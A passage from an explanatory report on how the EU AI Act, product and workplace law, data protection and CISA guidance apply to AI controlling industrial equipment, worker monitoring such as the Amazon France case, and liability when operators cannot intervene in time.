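| AI that sets a petrochemical furnace | Pressure-equipment law | Unclear | Directly, from 2 August 2028 |
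| Software that scores operators | Employment | Yes, if it uses AI | Directly, from 2 December 2027 |

The robot cell closely matches one of the European Commission's examples of a safety component, a vision system that detects people and triggers a safe stop. A second AI in the cell might only plan faster arm movements. Its failure could also injure someone, but the two machine-learning categories for compulsory assessment cover only systems that ensure safety functions. The movement planner would therefore probably not be high-risk, and the people nearby would depend on the stop system and the fence for protection.

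Gas supply counts as critical infrastructure, but only its safety components are high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, another law firm's summary, explains that the draft guidelines exclude systems that optimise performance, efficiency or cost without directly protecting anything. The European Commission's draft gives the example of software that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline, which is excluded because it does not directly control safety functions and the existing safety systems work independently of it. The Commission also excludes software that forecasts imbalances in an electricity grid because it sees no direct link to harm, although it accepts that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability.

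An AI that opens valves and runs compressors by itself has a more direct effect. If it lets the pressure drop too far, flames in homes may go out, and unburned gas may escape when the pressure returns. Under the amended definition, that risk should make the AI a safety component. But a recital (an explanatory passage) in the AI Act describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but aren't necessary for it to function. A gas network cannot function without balancing, so an AI that does the balancing may not qualify. The Commission wrote its examples before the amendment took effect, so the final guidelines will need to resolve this.

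Cuatrecasas reports that, under the draft, a system with human involvement can still be classified as high-risk because classification depends on its intended purpose. Yet the Commission excludes several electricity-grid systems from the high-risk category, partly because they only inform a person in the control centre. Suppliers therefore have a reason to describe a product as advisory, even if operators have 25 seconds to check each proposal and approve nearly all of them.

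Petrochemical production is not on the infrastructure list, so AI that adjusts a furnace can be high-risk only through product law. Furnace tubes may carry hydrocarbons under pressure, and pressure equipment remains in Section A. As with the household gas appliance, AI that adjusts fuel and air to save energy could therefore qualify if its failure could overheat a tube until it burst. The Commission's draft requires more than a theoretical possibility of harm, so a supplier would probably argue that the separate safety instrumented system prevents such a failure from causing harm. That argument is incomplete if the controller makes the plant rely on the safety system's automatic shutdown more often.

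It is also unclear which product such an AI belongs to. The draft guidelines cover software supplied as an update, an add-on or a remote service. But an optimiser for many furnaces and crackers, like Borouge International's, is hard to describe as a component of any one of them. If a European plant's optimiser were not classed as high-risk, Article 14 would not apply to the optimiser, though other laws would still require the plant to prevent major accidents.

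The AI Act applies more clearly to software that scores a furnace operator than to the AI that runs the furnace. Its Annex III includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. From December 2027, employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before they use such software, and a competent person must be able to disregard its scores. A simple count of overrides probably isn't AI, so only data protection and labour law would restrict it.

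### Duplicated rules or a gap in protection

Industry argued that machinery should be moved because manufacturers faced two overlapping sets of rules. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), lawyers at Taylor Wessing, say the change replaced a dual system in which the AI Act and product safety law both applied. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should not, in principle, need separate conformity assessments for an AI safety component and the complete machine.

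However, the AI Act had already reduced this duplication by making its requirements part of the assessment that product law requires. The Commission's draft guidelines call this a single compliance framework. Manufacturers would still have had to follow two laws and two sets of standards, which would burden a small robot maker, but less than two full assessments would. Cuatrecasas reports that Parliament wanted to move all the product laws in the same way, but the final text moved only machinery.

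A union representing people who work beside these machines could object that the delay leaves a gap in protection. The AI requirements were originally due to apply to machinery from August 2027. They will now apply up to a year later, provided the Commission finishes its delegated acts on time. The Machinery Regulation's safety rules apply in the meantime, but they do not include Article 14's list of what human overseers must be able to do.

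The union would have a stronger objection to the omission of the AI Act's Article 26 from the rules the Commission must transfer. That article requires deployers to give overseers training and authority, and employers to inform workers before using high-risk AI, but it no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. The European Union's amendment requires the delegated acts to reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 14, and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. Leaving out Article 26 is understandable, because the Machinery Regulation mainly addresses manufacturers. General workplace safety law still requires employers to assess risks and train staff, so the size of the gap depends on how national inspectors apply that law to AI.

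### What an employer may record

Data protection law applies to monitoring whether or not the software uses AI. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer needs a lawful basis and a specific purpose for recording an operator, must explain the recording, and may keep only the data it needs, for no longer than necessary. Consent is rarely a sound basis, because employees may fear the consequences of refusing. Health data, such as a heart condition inferred from a wearable, have stricter protection.

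A dispute about Amazon's French warehouses shows how regulators and courts apply these principles. Employees there carry scanners that record their tasks as they do them. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) announced that the French data protection authority had fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million in December 2023 for an "excessively intrusive" monitoring system and for failings in video surveillance. The authority objected to three indicators in particular:

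- **"Stow machine gun"** flagged items that an employee scanned less than 1.25 seconds apart while storing them.
- **Idle time** flagged a scanner that had been inactive for more than ten minutes.
- **Latency time** covered scanner activity just before and after breaks.

The CNIL also considered it unnecessary to keep all the data for 31 days when managers could consult the current day's figures. BCLP's *Employee monitoring* (2024) reports that Amazon responded by switching off the first indicator and raising the idle threshold to 30 minutes.

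France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, reduced the fine to €15 million on 23 December 2025, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*. The court found all three indicators lawful, accepting that the first was used to find storage errors without setting a working speed, the second ignored short pauses, and the third covered only limited periods. But it upheld the finding on retention because Amazon had not shown why it needed to keep every indicator for 31 days for purposes such as work planning and performance evaluation.

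By the same reasoning, a plant could probably record overrides for a narrow purpose such as finding faults in the controller. It would have to justify how long it keeps each kind of data, though 31 days is not a general maximum. The court ruled on warehouse work in France, so regulators elsewhere may judge monitoring in a control room differently.

The AI Act also bans emotion recognition in the workplace, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes. The ban has applied since February 2025 and has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. It normally allows a camera that warns a tired operator, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state, but not one that rates whether the operator seems angry or bored. Software that infers stress from heart rate is harder to classify, but it would not count as a safety measure, whatever the employer called it, if the results went into appraisals.

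In Germany, employees can influence monitoring before it starts through works councils, the bodies they elect to represent them. The Works Constitution Act gives these councils a right of co-determination over technical devices that monitor behaviour or performance. Labour courts apply this right to any device suitable for such monitoring, even if the employer intends to use it for something else. An employer would therefore normally need the council's agreement to keep an override log that identifies operators, and a conciliation board decides if the two sides cannot agree. This gives the council leverage to negotiate limits on how the employer uses the log, but only at workplaces where employees have elected a council.

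### Official advice outside the AI Act

The guidance that CISA issued in December 2025 with Australian and other partner agencies is voluntary, but some of its advice on control is more specific than Article 14. It recommends limiting AI's active control of industrial equipment without a human in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. It concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial environments. Operators should learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own senses.

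This advice is easier to follow in a plant where the AI makes a few important decisions a day than in one where it moves valves every few seconds. CISA allows for this by suggesting safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state as points at which a person must intervene. An agent like the one tested at Ruwais would need such points to meet the guidance.

The United States and Britain rely more on general safety law. US process-safety rules require plants with highly hazardous chemicals to review changes in technology before making them, which would normally include introducing a learned controller. British employers must reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable. Both can cover an AI that no legislator anticipated, but unlike Article 14, neither lists what operators must be able to do.

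### Who answers for an impossible intervention

Suppose the reactor with the fouled exchanger injures a worker because its supervisor cut the feed two minutes too late, even though the supervisor had the authority to stop the AI and did everything correctly. The AI Act provides for fines, not compensation, so other laws would largely determine who is liable.

The supervisor should have a good defence, because personal fault generally depends on what a reasonably careful person could have done in the same position, and nobody on duty could have completed the intervention in time. The employer has a weaker defence. EU workplace safety law makes employers responsible for safety in every aspect of the work, and workers' own duties do not remove that responsibility. Here, the employer put the controller into service, chose when the alarm would sound and relied on a person to respond.

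The supplier may be liable too. The EU's revised product liability rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treat software as a product. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving negligence. The worker's lawyers could argue that a controller is defective if it spends 60 days compensating for fouling without warning. The supplier might reply that it had instructed the plant to check the valve every week. These rules do not cover damage to property used only for business, so the plant would have to recover its own losses under its contract with the supplier or national law.

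How courts divide the blame will often depend on records. CISA advises companies to log the AI's actions under an identity separate from any human user's. Otherwise, the log might attribute the AI's valve movements to the operator who was signed in.

Drill results could matter even more. If the plant had timed the intervention at 12 minutes in a simulator and left the alarm unchanged, it knew that its supervisor could not act in time. If it had never timed the intervention, it relied on an untested safeguard. Either way, the company could not credibly defend itself by pointing out that the supervisor was allowed to press stop.
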